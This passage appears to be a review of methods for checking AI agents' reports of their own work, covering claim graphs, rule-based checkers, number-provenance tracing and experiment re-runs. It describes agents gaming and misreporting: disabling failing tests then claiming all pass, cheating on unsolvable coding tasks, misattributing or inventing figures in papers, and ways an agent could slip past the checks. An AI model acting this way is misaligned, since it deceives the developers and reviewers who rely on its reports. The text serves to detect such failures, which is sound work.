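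The "produces", "checked_by" and "supports" edges help a reader distinguish doing something from verifying it. In the billing case, E5 produces a new version of tax.py, and a "checked_by" edge links that version to the test run in E6. If a claim that the bug was gone had a "produces" edge behind it but no successful check, a reader could easily see that the fix hadn't been verified. The graph could also expose the skipped tests. E7 produces a changed test file and E8 uses it, so a reader who starts from the passing result can trace it back to the edit that made it possible. However, LEDGER identifies files from the text of commands and their output, so the tracer has to infer the link if the test command doesn't name the test file.

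Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent cleaned hourly air-quality readings and described the typical daily pattern of each pollutant. Its first script failed because it needed an optional package that was not installed. The graph linked the final claim to the report, tables and plot, then back through the successful rerun and the repair to the failed attempt. A reader could also open the table of missing values beside the results and judge whether the data were good enough to support them.

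In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python network library. The function finds a shortest path that passes through given points in order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how the library's existing functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. The final report mentioned only one passing run. The graph showed that the earlier run had tested the path-finding and that the added test covered the safeguard, so a reader could see what each check established.

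These examples make a good case that the graph is convenient, but they are weak evidence that it helps readers catch overclaims. Kim and colleagues report no detection rate and no comparison with readers who had only the transcript. They also acknowledge that everything above the trace records is interpretation, and that the tracer's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A "supports" edge is therefore one model's interpretation that some evidence justifies a claim, even though it appears in the same diagram as recorded facts, so the interface keeps the original records and the tracer's own log available. Kim and colleagues suggest marking which parts of the graph come from fixed code and which from the model, and rebuilding the same session several times to see whether the links stay the same.

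### Having agents emit claims as data

Much of this reconstruction would be unnecessary if agents recorded their claims in a form software could read. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose such a format for scientific work in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*. Each claim becomes a record with its own identifier, just as a dataset or a draft does. An evidence binding links the claim to a source and can record which field the agent read, the value it found and how that value bears on the claim. A verifier adds a separate verdict, such as "supported", "contradicted" or "needs human review".

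The main example is a draft paper that reports an improvement of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. The trace contains separate records for the experiment log, the draft and the claim, and the claim is linked to a specific row and value in the results. A numerical checker compares the two figures, marks the claim "unsupported" and records the reason. A reader can then list every unsupported claim in the final draft without reading through each of the agent's calls.

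The format also allows software only to add to the record, so a corrected claim does not erase the original. Every final claim must have an evidence binding, a failed verification or a label marking it as unsupported. If someone removes private data, the record of the event must remain so that readers can tell hidden evidence from missing evidence.

LEDGER guesses which evidence the agent relied on, whereas in Yin and colleagues' proposal the agent states it. This makes the link easier to check but no more trustworthy, since the billing agent could still bind "All 43 tests pass" to the misleading exit status of E8. The format also still requires claim splitting, because an agent could write a sentence in its report without creating a record for it, and only a comparison with the prose would reveal the omission. In Yin and colleagues' own example, a separate step extracts the claim from the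 draft. Their proposal has not been tested in a trial, though they suggest one that would measure how quickly reviewers find unsupported claims with and without the records.

*EPISTEME* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents and adds a check that does not rely on the agent's choice of evidence. The agent declares the purpose of each command as it runs, such as only reading files or undoing an earlier change. The surrounding software observes the command's effects and stores them with the declaration in a journal outside the agent's workspace. If a supposedly read-only command changes a file, the software records a contradiction. Each declaration covers a single command, so the declarations do not replace a check of the final report. But the observed effects would be better evidence for "I changed no other files" than a search for editing commands, because they can reveal a change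 that the command's name does not suggest.

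## Checking claims by fixed rules

Once a checker has matched a claim to log entries, a short program can often determine whether they agree. Because the program follows fixed rules, it gives the same answer every time and can show which comparison failed, and confident wording in the report doesn't affect the result. This works only when the claim and the log entries are both exact.

### The rules

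*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes Evidence-Carrying Termination, which lets an agent declare a task complete only if its final claims pass a fixed series of checks. The procedure below follows the same pattern and adds rules from NabaOS and SAURON. The program takes one claim at a time, together with the log entries that claim cites.

1. Look up every cited identifier. If the log has no such entry, the claim fails.
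2. If the log uses signed receipts, recompute each signature. If one does not match, the claim fails.
3. Check that the call succeeded and was of the right kind, such as an edit for a claim about an edit. If not, the claim fails.
4. Compare every count, name and other value in the claim with the recorded field. If any differ, the claim fails.
5. If the claim says that a search found nothing, require a successful search with an empty result.
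6. If the claim covers "all" of something, get the full list of items and remove those the agent covered. If any are left, the claim fails.
7. If the claim says that the agent changed nothing else, list every write in the whole log and remove the ones the report admits. If any are left, the claim fails.
8. If the claim says more than these rules can test, mark it as unresolved. Otherwise it passes.

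The last step prevents the common mistake of accepting a whole claim when the log supports only part of it. In SAURON, a successful check verifies a claim only if the claim states exactly the fact that the program tested. Without that restriction, "I fixed the rounding bug in tax.py" would pass because the log contains an edit to tax.py.

Liu's program returns every failure with a reason code, such as missing evidence or wrong scope, so the agent can see what to repair. It also recomputes derived values. The agent must pick an operation from a fixed list, such as a sum or a difference, and the program applies it to the recorded inputs.

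Some claims need a rule that combines several log entries. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote cards that define when a coding agent has seen enough to know that it is blocked. For a source folder that the agent has no permission to change, the log must show a refused edit and also that the agent either checked who owns the files or tried and failed to change the permissions. They used the cards to judge when agents should have stopped. The same cards could test a report's claim that "I could not edit the file because I lacked permission", but someone has to write a card for each kind of obstacle.

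### The billing report under the rules

The table applies the rules to the billing agent's claims, with suitable citations added, and to three other sentences it might have written.

| Claim | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed all six files (E1–E4)" | 6 | Fails, with three files untouched |
| "I edited tax.py (E5)" | 3 | Passes |
| "The rounding bug is gone (E5)" | 8 | Unresolved |
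| "All 43 tests pass (E8)" | 4 | Fails, because E8 records 41 |
| "I changed no other files" | 7 | Fails, because of E7 |
| "All 43 tests pass (E19)" | 1 | Fails, because there is no E19 |
| "I found no rounding code in refund.py (E4)" | 5 | Fails, because E4 returned lines from that file |
| "41 tests pass, none fail (E8)" | 4 | Passes |

The rules catch three of the agent's four original sentences. Rule 6 relies on Smyth and colleagues' line matching to identify the touched files.

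The program accepts "41 tests pass, none fail" because it matches E8, and nothing in the sentence directs the program to E7, where the agent switched off the two failing tests. A programmer could add a rule that any sentence about test results must also give the number skipped. That rule would catch this case, but an agent could get around it by rewriting the two tests to always pass. E8 would then record 43 passes, and "All 43 tests pass" would satisfy every rule on the list.

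### Claims of absence

Rules 5 and 7 are harder to write than they look. An empty result is evidence only if the search worked, and the REPORT-OPS gate accounts for this. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes contracts for business agents, gives the example of a system that treats a facility as having no capacity because a database timed out. The paper's contracts also give stale evidence a separate status.

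The search must also have covered the full scope of the claim. The test instructions in *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) allow a definite "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. Complete records for another period or another person don't count. *GroundEval* (2026), a rule-based test for agents, scores the search as well as the answer. If an agent correctly answers that no one wrote a review after a particular incident, it must also have looked in the places where a review would be. In the billing case, an empty search for "round(" would not prove that a file does no rounding, since code can round a number without calling that function.

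Tools can make a partial result look complete. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a search tool returned "Found 20 document(s)" without indicating that there might be more. The agent gave 20 as the total, and a model that checked the answer against the tool's output wrongly accepted it. A rule that compared the two numbers would also have accepted it.

To check the claim "I changed nothing else", the software in *EPISTEME* hashes every file in the workspace before and after each call and compares the two sets of hashes. It does not rely on the text of commands.

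This reliably detects changes within the workspace, but it can catch a false claim only if the agent makes one. In EPISTEME's tests, agents cheated in 49 runs on coding tasks that they could not pass honestly. Comparing declared purpose with actual effects found a mismatch in only three. Agents did most of the cheating through file-editing tools, for which the software assigns the purpose, so they had declared nothing false. The agents' written reasons revealed the cheating in 44 runs, but people had to read them to find it.

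### How NabaOS sorts claims

Basu's NabaOS checks each claim according to the kind of source the agent could have for it. The categories come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified sources of knowledge.

| Class | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | "Alice sent you 3 emails" | Find the cited receipt, verify its signature, and compare the count and facts |
| Inferred | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | Confirm that the premises exist, such as emails from Alice |
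| Testimony | "Reuters expects interest rates to rise" | Confirm that the agent fetched a page from that source |
| Absence | "No emails matched your query" | Confirm that the tool returned zero results |
| Ungrounded | A claim with no evidence from any tool | Flag it as unverifiable |

Basu also lists a sixth class, comparison, but the step-by-step protocol includes no check for it.

A pass is much weaker evidence for some classes of claim than for others. For an observed claim, the program compares the claim's content with the record. For an inference, it confirms only that there was something to infer from, so "Alice seems worried" and "Alice seems delighted about the deadline" would both pass. The testimony check likewise confirms the visit to Reuters but not the page's content. The absence check could treat a failed search as one that found nothing, because the printed receipt has no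 exit status.

In every prompt, NabaOS asks the model to classify its own claims and list them at the end of its response, with the class and receipt identifier for each. About 92% of responses from Claude, 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from open-weight models complied. If the list is missing, NabaOS treats the whole response as ungrounded, which is cautious but would give readers many warnings about true statements.

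Without the model's cooperation, the program can detect an identifier that does not exist, a count that differs from the receipt, or a claim of no results when there were some. It relies on the labels mainly to separate inferences from observations. Basu acknowledges that a model could evade that part of the system by labelling every inference as an observation.

### What NabaOS caught

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 written scenarios, each with a user's request, simulated tool results and an agent's response. A third had no errors, and the other 1,200 each contained one of six kinds of error, split equally by kind and across English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. NabaOS caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the error-free scenarios, adding about 12 milliseconds per response. The best alternative, a small classifier that used only features of the response, caught 68% with 10%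 false alarms.

| Error | How Basu created it | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | Cite an identifier that does not exist | 94.2% |
| False absence | Replace the answer with "no results found" | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | Change a name, price or similar value | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | Change "3 emails" to "5 emails" | 87.6% |
| Inference stated as fact | Word an inference as if the tool had returned it | 82.3% |
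| Invented source | Cite a web page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

These figures are inconsistent. Each kind of error appears 200 times, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87.2%, not the reported 91%. The rates by language average 90.8%, close to the reported figure, but both breakdowns cover the same 1,200 errors and should give the same average. They differ by more than 40 scenarios. None of the six rates corresponds to a whole number out of 200, so they may be averages over several runs or models. The safest estimate is that NabaOS caught between 87% and 91% of the errors.

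NabaOS missed nearly 6% of invented tool calls, which is also odd because looking up an identifier that does not exist should fail every time. The misses most likely happened before the lookup, when the program was extracting the response's claims. The results for Chinese, the weakest language at 88.7%, support this explanation. Chinese groups large numbers in ten-thousands, and Basu reports that the program sometimes misread them.

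The larger problem is that Basu created most of the errors by changing an identifier, a count or a field, the same things NabaOS compares to find errors. NabaOS detected a smaller share of inferences stated as fact, where the error lies in the wording. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler and occur in different proportions.

Liu's Evidence-Carrying Termination wrongly accepted none of 288 faulty answers to questions about synthetic data and rejected none of 36 correct ones. A language model that read the whole record accepted 56 of the faulty answers and rejected 18 of the correct ones. But Liu had designed the faults to match the method's rules, and notes that the result does not establish how the method would handle unfamiliar errors. In a second experiment, with live agents, the method let none of 18 runs with three new kinds of fault stop too early, which is encouraging,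 but the sample is small.

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) reports a test in which fixed rules caught the defects they were written for and missed others. The researchers altered 24 files of evidence about computer networks, for example by using an outdated snapshot or presenting a monitoring summary as raw device output. All 24 passed the system's existing rule-based gate, which had no rules for those defects. A second program, written for the four kinds of defect in the test, rejected all 24 and accepted all six unaltered files.

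Rules may also add little accuracy when a strong model is available. Sanayei and colleagues removed SAURON's mechanical checks and sent exact claims to its model checker instead. The overall score, which combines detection rate and precision, did not change on 860 decisions. Removing the model checker lowered it from 0.96 to about 0.93. Exact claims were relatively rare in their test, and the model handled them well. The better reasons to use rules are that anyone can rerun them and get the same answer, and that text written to sway a model has no effect on a comparison of two numbers.

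### How many flags would be right

Two-thirds of Basu's scenarios contained an error, but the proportion could be far lower in ordinary use. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses contained an error. NabaOS would flag 91% of those 50, or about 45, and 4% of the 950 correct responses, or 38. About 55% of those roughly 83 flags would be correct.

The uncertainty over the detection rate hardly affects the share of flags that are correct, which would be 53% at a detection rate of 87.2%. The false-alarm rate matters much more, and halving it to 2% would raise that share to about 70%.

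If the error rate were 37%, as in Yang and colleagues' sample of coding reports, about 93% of flags would be correct by the same calculation. But NabaOS would probably catch far fewer than 91% of coding agents' false claims, because most of those claims are not wrong counts or invented identifiers.

### Verdicts beyond pass and fail

A checker that can only accept or reject has to mislabel claims like "The rounding bug is gone" when the log neither supports nor contradicts them. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, adds the verdict "accept-unproven". The receiving software marks a message this way if, for example, an agent says its tests passed and the only evidence is its own report.

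NabaOS instead gives users five trust levels. In Basu's tests, 98.7% of claims rated "Fully Verified" were correct, compared with 94.2% for "Mostly Verified", 82.5% for "Partial" and 23.4% for "Unreliable". Claims rated "Ungrounded" were correct 71.2% of the time, so a lack of evidence usually didn't mean a claim was wrong.

*GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents four verdicts for robots that must remember earlier events. One model processes the camera images and proposes lines for a written memory, such as "completed: press the first button". Before the memory stores a line, a program compares it with what an object detector found in the same images.

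- Admit stores the claim. The button has disappeared under the gripper, so the robot has pressed it.
- Defer holds the claim back and checks it again at each later step. The button is still visible, so the robot keeps trying.
- Correct stores a repaired version, for example by replacing the stated position of an object with the detected one.
- Reject discards the claim, either as a duplicate or because a program can judge that kind of claim better than the model.

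The researchers switched off one verdict at a time and measured how often simulated robots completed their tasks. Without deferral, success on two button-pressing tasks fell from 84% to 57% and from 36% to 13%, because the model reported presses when it expected them rather than when it saw them. Without rejection, success on two route-tracing tasks fell from 99% to 3% and from 57% to 7%. In those tasks, the model could do no better than chance at telling which way a line curved, and rejection had let a geometric calculation replace its answer. Correction had the smallest effect, raising success by four to seven percentage points on the tasks where it helped.

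Across all 16 tasks, the full set of checks raised average success from 51% to 66%. It raised a much smaller model's success from 32% to 57%, so the checks helped the less reliable model more.

Some of these verdicts would transfer well to work reports. For example, a checker could defer its verdict on "The rounding bug is gone" and ask the agent to run a test that rounds a known amount. This works only while the agent can still act, since a finished job produces no new evidence.

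Automatic correction is riskier. If a program changed "43 tests pass" to "41 tests pass", the report would still leave out the skipped tests, and the developer would no longer see the wrong number that might have made them suspicious. Unlike in a robot's memory, where only the correct position matters, the reader of a work report also needs to know that the agent got it wrong, so a checker should show the original claim beside any correction.

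### What rules cannot judge

Fixed rules are best at catching claims that misreport something the agent observed. Only 13.3% of Yang and colleagues' 339 false or unsupported claims from real coding sessions were of this kind, which gives some idea of how many fall outside the rules. Of the 339 claims, 3.2% got a quantity wrong, 3.8% misstated what the agent had done, and 6.2% misstated the result of a check. In one case, an agent reported that the number of pending to-do items had risen from six to 14 when the folder listing showed ten, an error that a program could have caught by counting.

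Fixed rules can miss errors in paraphrases because a sentence can match every recorded field and still misstate the source. A NabaOS receipt might record the sender "Alice" and the subject "Deadline update". The sentence "Alice wrote to extend the deadline" matches both fields, even if her email moved the deadline earlier. Basu acknowledges that a subtly misleading paraphrase may pass.

Inferences are also difficult to check, because a program can confirm that the premises are in the log but not that the conclusion follows from them. In 7.4% of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent presented an unproven cause as established. One agent reported that a particular audio component was producing a silent stream. The log did show a problem with silent playback, but nothing the agent had observed singled out that component. The agent then wrote a replacement that built successfully, but the successful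 build did not show that the original component had caused the problem.

The rules don't check whether a test is adequate, which is probably their most serious gap because a passing test is the evidence that developers trust most. Another agent in the same study rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program that would normally use it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Every rule in the list would have accepted a citation to that test, because the test existed, passed and produced the result the agent stated.

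Requiring agents to run a check before they claim success reduces false claims. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) tested a system that turns a goal into a series of steps, each with a check that a program can run. The agent can declare the job done only if every check has run and passed. The system falsely declared success in 0.95% of 1,050 runs, compared with 8.1% and 25% for two other ways of running agents on the same tasks. However, it sometimes fails to report work it has completed. In a small pilot, it completed four tasks correctly but reported only two, because time ran out before the final checks on the others.

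Deng proves that the system cannot falsely report success if three conditions hold: a check passes only when its step is really complete, the agent cannot skip a check, and the checks together cover the whole goal. Ordinary code can enforce the second condition, but the third depends on the model that writes the plan. In an early trial, the goal was to reject five kinds of dangerous file path, but a weak model wrote only one check, that the code raised an error, and the agent passed it with one line of code.

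Deng then added a program that compares each plan with the wording of the goal, for example to confirm that every file named in the goal appears in at least one check. This program would have caught all three false successes found in the early trials. The main test still produced ten false successes, which Deng attributes to checks that did not cover the goal.

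## Tracing reported numbers to the run that produced them

When a claim cites a log entry, a fixed rule can easily compare the claim's number with that entry. Without a citation, the checker has to search for the number, and finding it somewhere in the log does not prove the claim.

Suppose an agent trains an existing model (the baseline) and a new one. It trains each model three times with different seeds, which are numbers that set the random choices made during training. The log records six accuracies but no averages.

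| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average (not in the log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| New model | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The agent then reports that the new model reaches an accuracy of 0.87. A search for 0.87 finds a match, but that value is the baseline's best result. A reader who compares 0.87 with the baseline's average would see a gain of four percentage points instead of one. The same kind of search would find no match for 0.84, even though that is the new model's true average.

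Misattribution means reporting a real recorded value as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run. It differs from fabrication, which means inventing a value that no experiment produced. To catch misattribution, a checker has to find which run, file or tool call the number came from (its provenance).

### Real numbers in the wrong place

The best evidence on misattribution comes from research papers that agents wrote for a benchmark. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open research problems, nearly all proposed by scientists with ties to US national laboratories. The agents had to run experiments and write a paper on each problem, and were told that the numbers must trace to a log. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, failed 114 of the 135 papers on research integrity. In 85 papers it found numbers that contradicted the evidence, and in 68 it found false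 claims of completed work.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that all its planned experiments had finished. The program took its list of experiments from the launch script, which had left out four of them. It therefore logged that 41 of 41 were complete without checking the missing four.

A failed integrity check does not show whether an agent invented a number or misattributed it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Beyond fabrication*. They first re-analysed all 540 released judgments, four for each paper, criterion by criterion. Papers failed 52% of the criteria that compared the paper with its code, 38% of those on whether numbers traced to records, and only 1% of those about hard-coded results. Typical faults included claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and claiming ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

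Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Annotators saw each number in context, beside the three best-matching entries from the agent's files, and could open other files.

| Label | Numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 | The files give this value for the quantity described |
| Wrong source | 47 | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic |
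| Not found | 6 | Nothing in the files supports the value |
| Not a claim | 45 | The number is a setting or an extraction error |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else. By design, the sample included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers come from the wrong source.

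| What the paper reported | Where the value occurred |
|---|---|
| A proposed method's error, 0.045 | The standard deviation of a different run |
| A proposed method's fidelity, 0.9992 | The baseline's result |
| An average error over three seeds | One seed's result, or a different measure of error |
| A control's error, 0.144 | The result of a different version of the model |
| A multiplier for extra quantum operations, 1.57 | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |
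| A model's result, 0.1000 | A training setting |

The multiplier in this table suggests a weakness in the finding, because the agent probably did not copy it from a timer. The agent may have calculated or invented the value, which then matched the timer by chance. Chance matches are common in these files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something.

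An invented number would therefore often receive the "wrong source" label. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the matches were to unrelated lines such as timers, which suggests misattribution rather than invention. But their labels are much better evidence of where the values occur than of how they got into the papers. The six "not found" numbers don't prove fabrication either, since some came from earlier literature and others appear to be values the agent calculated while writing and never saved.

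The labels are fairly reliable. Two annotators, both from the research team, agreed on 94% of 48 numbers, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The score was 0.75 before the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

Searching for the value is almost useless for catching unsupported numbers, whether agents copied or invented them. It accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 87% in another.

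Papers from longer runs failed more integrity criteria, but this link disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for which agent wrote the paper and which problem it was working on.

### How the checker works

An ancestor of this kind of check is statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values from the test statistics printed in psychology papers and found an inconsistency in about half of them. Agents leave their result files behind, so a program can also look for the experiment behind each number. Yin and colleagues proposed such a checker but did not build it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built and tested one that uses no language model:

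1. **Collect the claims.** The program takes every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. It also keeps the words that give the number its context. In a sentence, these come from the surrounding 160 characters. In a table, they come from the row label, column heading and caption.
2. **Collect candidate sources.** It reads the numbers in result files and logs, along with the words that identify each one, such as the file path and column heading. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number that the agent typed is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
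3. **Match the values.** A recorded value matches if it equals the claimed value when rounded to the same number of decimal places. A recorded 0.0804 can also match a reported 8.04%. The program sets aside matches in long lists of raw data, which are rarely the source of a reported result.
4. **Score the context.** It measures how many words the claim shares with each matching entry and keeps the highest score.
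5. **Try nearby decoys.** It replaces the claimed value with up to ten nearby values and scores each one in the same way. For 0.87, the decoys are 0.85, 0.89, 0.83, 0.91 and so on, up to 0.10 away.
6. **Give a verdict.** It certifies the claim if the context score is high enough and no decoy scores as well. It calls the claim "untraced" if no value matched and "unattributed" otherwise.

The context score is:

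score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in the claim and entry together × words in the claim)

A claim needs a score of at least 0.12. The program then calculates how unusual that score is among the decoys:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of decoys)

With ten decoys, p is 1/11 (0.09) if the claimed value beats them all and 2/11 (0.18) if one decoy matches or beats it. The limit for certification is 0.1, so one such decoy is enough to block it.

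Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed both thresholds before anyone labelled a claim, so they could not tune the thresholds to the labels. They made one later correction, after noticing that the program was treating copies of the agent's own paper as evidence. This was before they drew the second sample of papers, which was reserved for testing the finished checker.

Suppose the context of the false claim about the new model consists of the words "new", "model" and "accuracy". The entry for the baseline's 0.87 has the words "baseline", "seed1" and "accuracy". They share one word out of five, so the score is 1 ÷ √(5 × 3), or 0.26, which is high enough. But one decoy, 0.83, matches a real result of the new model. That entry shares two words out of four with the claim and scores 0.58. Because the decoy scores higher, the checker correctly leaves the claim unattributed.

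The checker could easily have got this wrong. If the new model's three results had been 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82, its average would still be 0.84, but no decoy would match any entry, so the false claim would pass both tests. Decoys can expose a doubtful match only if the log happens to contain one of their values.

Two real cases show the checker working as intended. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was 0.87487, named "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a model's result as 0.1000. That value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a training setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the claim. The annotators had also labeled this claim "wrong source".

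### What the checker found and missed

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled claims that reported results, and annotators judged 78 of those 85 (92%) traceable. On the held-out papers, 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable. With so few claims, the true rate there could plausibly be between 77% and 99%.

The context score accounted for most of the checker's rejections of misattributed numbers. On its own, it certified 103 claims, of which 95 were traceable, so adding the decoy test reduced the number of true claims certified without improving precision. The decoy test is most useful when an agent might have invented a number. To measure this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues set aside one more altered value for each claim, which the checker had not used as a decoy. The context score alone certified 18.9% of these false values, while the full checker certified 1.3%.

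Certification covers only about 23% of a paper's claims. After correction for how the researchers drew the samples, annotators could trace 72% of the uncertified claims in the first sample and 57% in the held-out one. A reader who took "not verified" to mean "false" would therefore usually be wrong.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, it found the right entry, but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. In six, a decoy matched equally well because the files contained many similar results with similar names. In the other 18, another entry scored higher than the correct one.

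The checker also skips whole numbers, since most are counts, indices or years. It would not check "All 43 tests pass" in the billing report, or a claim to have run ten seeds. A checker for ordinary work reports would need separate rules for counts.

In a test on 99 of the benchmark's papers, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. Astra's average comes from just four papers.

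The traceability of the agents' numbers cannot fully explain these differences, although Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute them to it. They argue that the differences do not simply come from some agents' files being easier for the checker to read, because it certified about half of the traceable claims in the labelled sample both for Sol and for the other agents combined. But the checker certified 76% of all Astra's numbers, which would hardly be possible if it could recognise only half of the traceable ones. It must have worked better on Astra's papers, perhaps because Astra named its results more clearly.

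A spot check can give a different impression from a full check. On the papers the checker covered, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% of the official judge's integrity criteria, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied an average of 2.4 criteria per paper on whether numbers could be traced. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus reported its main results correctly but included many other numbers that are hard to trace. They have not tested this on a labelled sample, and many of the uncertified numbers may be correct.

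Tracing is much easier when an agent stores results under clear labels. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that records every experimental value in a registry, under the condition that produced it. The writing model can read the registry but not change it. After the model drafts a paper, a program looks up each number under the relevant condition. The program rejects the draft if a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, and replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with visible placeholders.

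A lookup under "new model" would find no 0.87, so this program would catch the false claim. But the registry holds averages, standard deviations and results from individual seeds. As described, the lookup separates conditions but not these statistics, so it could accept the new model's best result, 0.86, as its average. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend the placeholder design, in which software inserts recorded values into the text.

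### A model verifier and a second judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the labelling task to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It received the annotators' written guide, the number in context and the three best-matching entries, but could not open other files. The model recognised about 95% of the traceable claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, all of them misattributed numbers. The checker accepted seven. On the 129 claims that no one had used for tuning, the gap was smaller. The model wrongly accepted 11 claims and the checker six.

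The better method depends on whether the aim is to approve claims or to flag them. The table, calculated from the published counts for all 211 claims, shows the results each method would get if it flagged every claim it did not accept.

| | Fixed checker | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 46 of 53 (87%) | 34 of 53 (64%) |
| Traceable claims wrongly flagged | 80 of 158 (51%) | About 8 of 158 (5%) |
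| Flags that are correct | 37% | About 81% |

The checker would catch more unsupported claims than the model, but most of its flags would be wrong. The model would raise far fewer false alarms and would miss over a third of the unsupported claims. Correcting for the sampling would change these figures, but most of the checker's flags would still be wrong.

The two methods work well together. Both accepted 52 of the claims not used for tuning, and 51 of those were traceable. Of the claims that the model accepted but the checker did not certify, 80% were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review. The model still depends on the checker's search, because it is given only the entries that the search finds.

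Alfaqeeh and colleagues replaced the word-overlap score with one from a model designed to compare sentences by meaning. With its threshold set to give the same precision, the new score certified fewer claims, 21 compared with 57 for the original. Names in result files often differ by a short code, such as "std" for a standard deviation, and exact matching preserves that difference.

The finding that 114 of 135 papers failed on integrity also depends on the judge. GPT-6 Astra, the official judge, was one of the nine agents under test and received the best score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. Opus passed 12, while Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers, and of the other eight, Opus passed seven and failed one.

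Each judge was consistent when it graded the same paper more than once, so random variation does not explain the disagreement. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight agents last, so the official ranking does not seem to be due only to a judge favouring its own company's models. Opus was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two judges also ran in different software, and nobody checked which was right when they disagreed. The share of papers that fail is therefore much less certain than the ranking.

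### Running the experiment again

A stronger check is to rerun the experiment and compare the result with the reported one. This can expose a false number even when the original log is missing or wrong.

As part of their audit of 75 papers, Meng and colleagues ran each submitted solution through the official scoring program and compared the result with the score in the paper. The scores matched in only 42% of papers from one of the five systems, but all 12 scores they checked for ScientistOne matched.

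Re-running a paper's code can reproduce a reported number even if the paper misdescribes how it was produced. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAgent, a system that checks both the number and the description. It first extracts the paper's claims, including the dataset, settings and reported value, and looks for the code that implements them. One model then plans the experiments, and another runs them. The second model may fix problems such as broken file paths, but must not change the method.

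Shen and colleagues started with a collection of 188 projects by research agents and excluded 92 that they could not check, mostly because datasets or trained models were unavailable. Of the remaining 96 projects, 33 reproduced their reported numbers. Manual inspection found that eight of those 33 had code that was inconsistent with the paper or had another serious fault. All eight would have passed a check that only re-ran the code, but ReAgent caught seven of them by inspecting the code.

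One project reported that a particular technique had reduced a model's error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique. Tracing 0.1539 to its run would not have revealed this, because the misleading part was the description of the method.

ReAgent also raised many false alarms. Its published scores imply that its code inspection flagged 23 of the 28 projects with inconsistencies and 16 of the 68 without any, so about 59% of its flags were correct. Its overall verdict on both the code and the results was right for 71% of projects, compared with 35% for Codex on the same model.

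A failed re-run is also weak evidence that a claim is false. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent obtained 30.66. The project's full process needed a trained model, but the file that should have contained it was a web page. ReAgent could run only the final scoring stage, so it labelled the case "Blocked" instead of "Mismatched". The 63 projects whose numbers were not reproduced include such cases, so they should not be counted as 63 false reports.

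Agents often fail to reproduce results even when the necessary materials are available. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), four agents each tried to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented at a machine-learning conference. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers whose authors had released the code, data and trained models. The best result was 15% for papers without released code. The study did not include Claude, GPT or Gemini models because of the cost, so stronger agents might do better. Re-running an agent's own recent work may also be easier, since its software and settings may still be in place.

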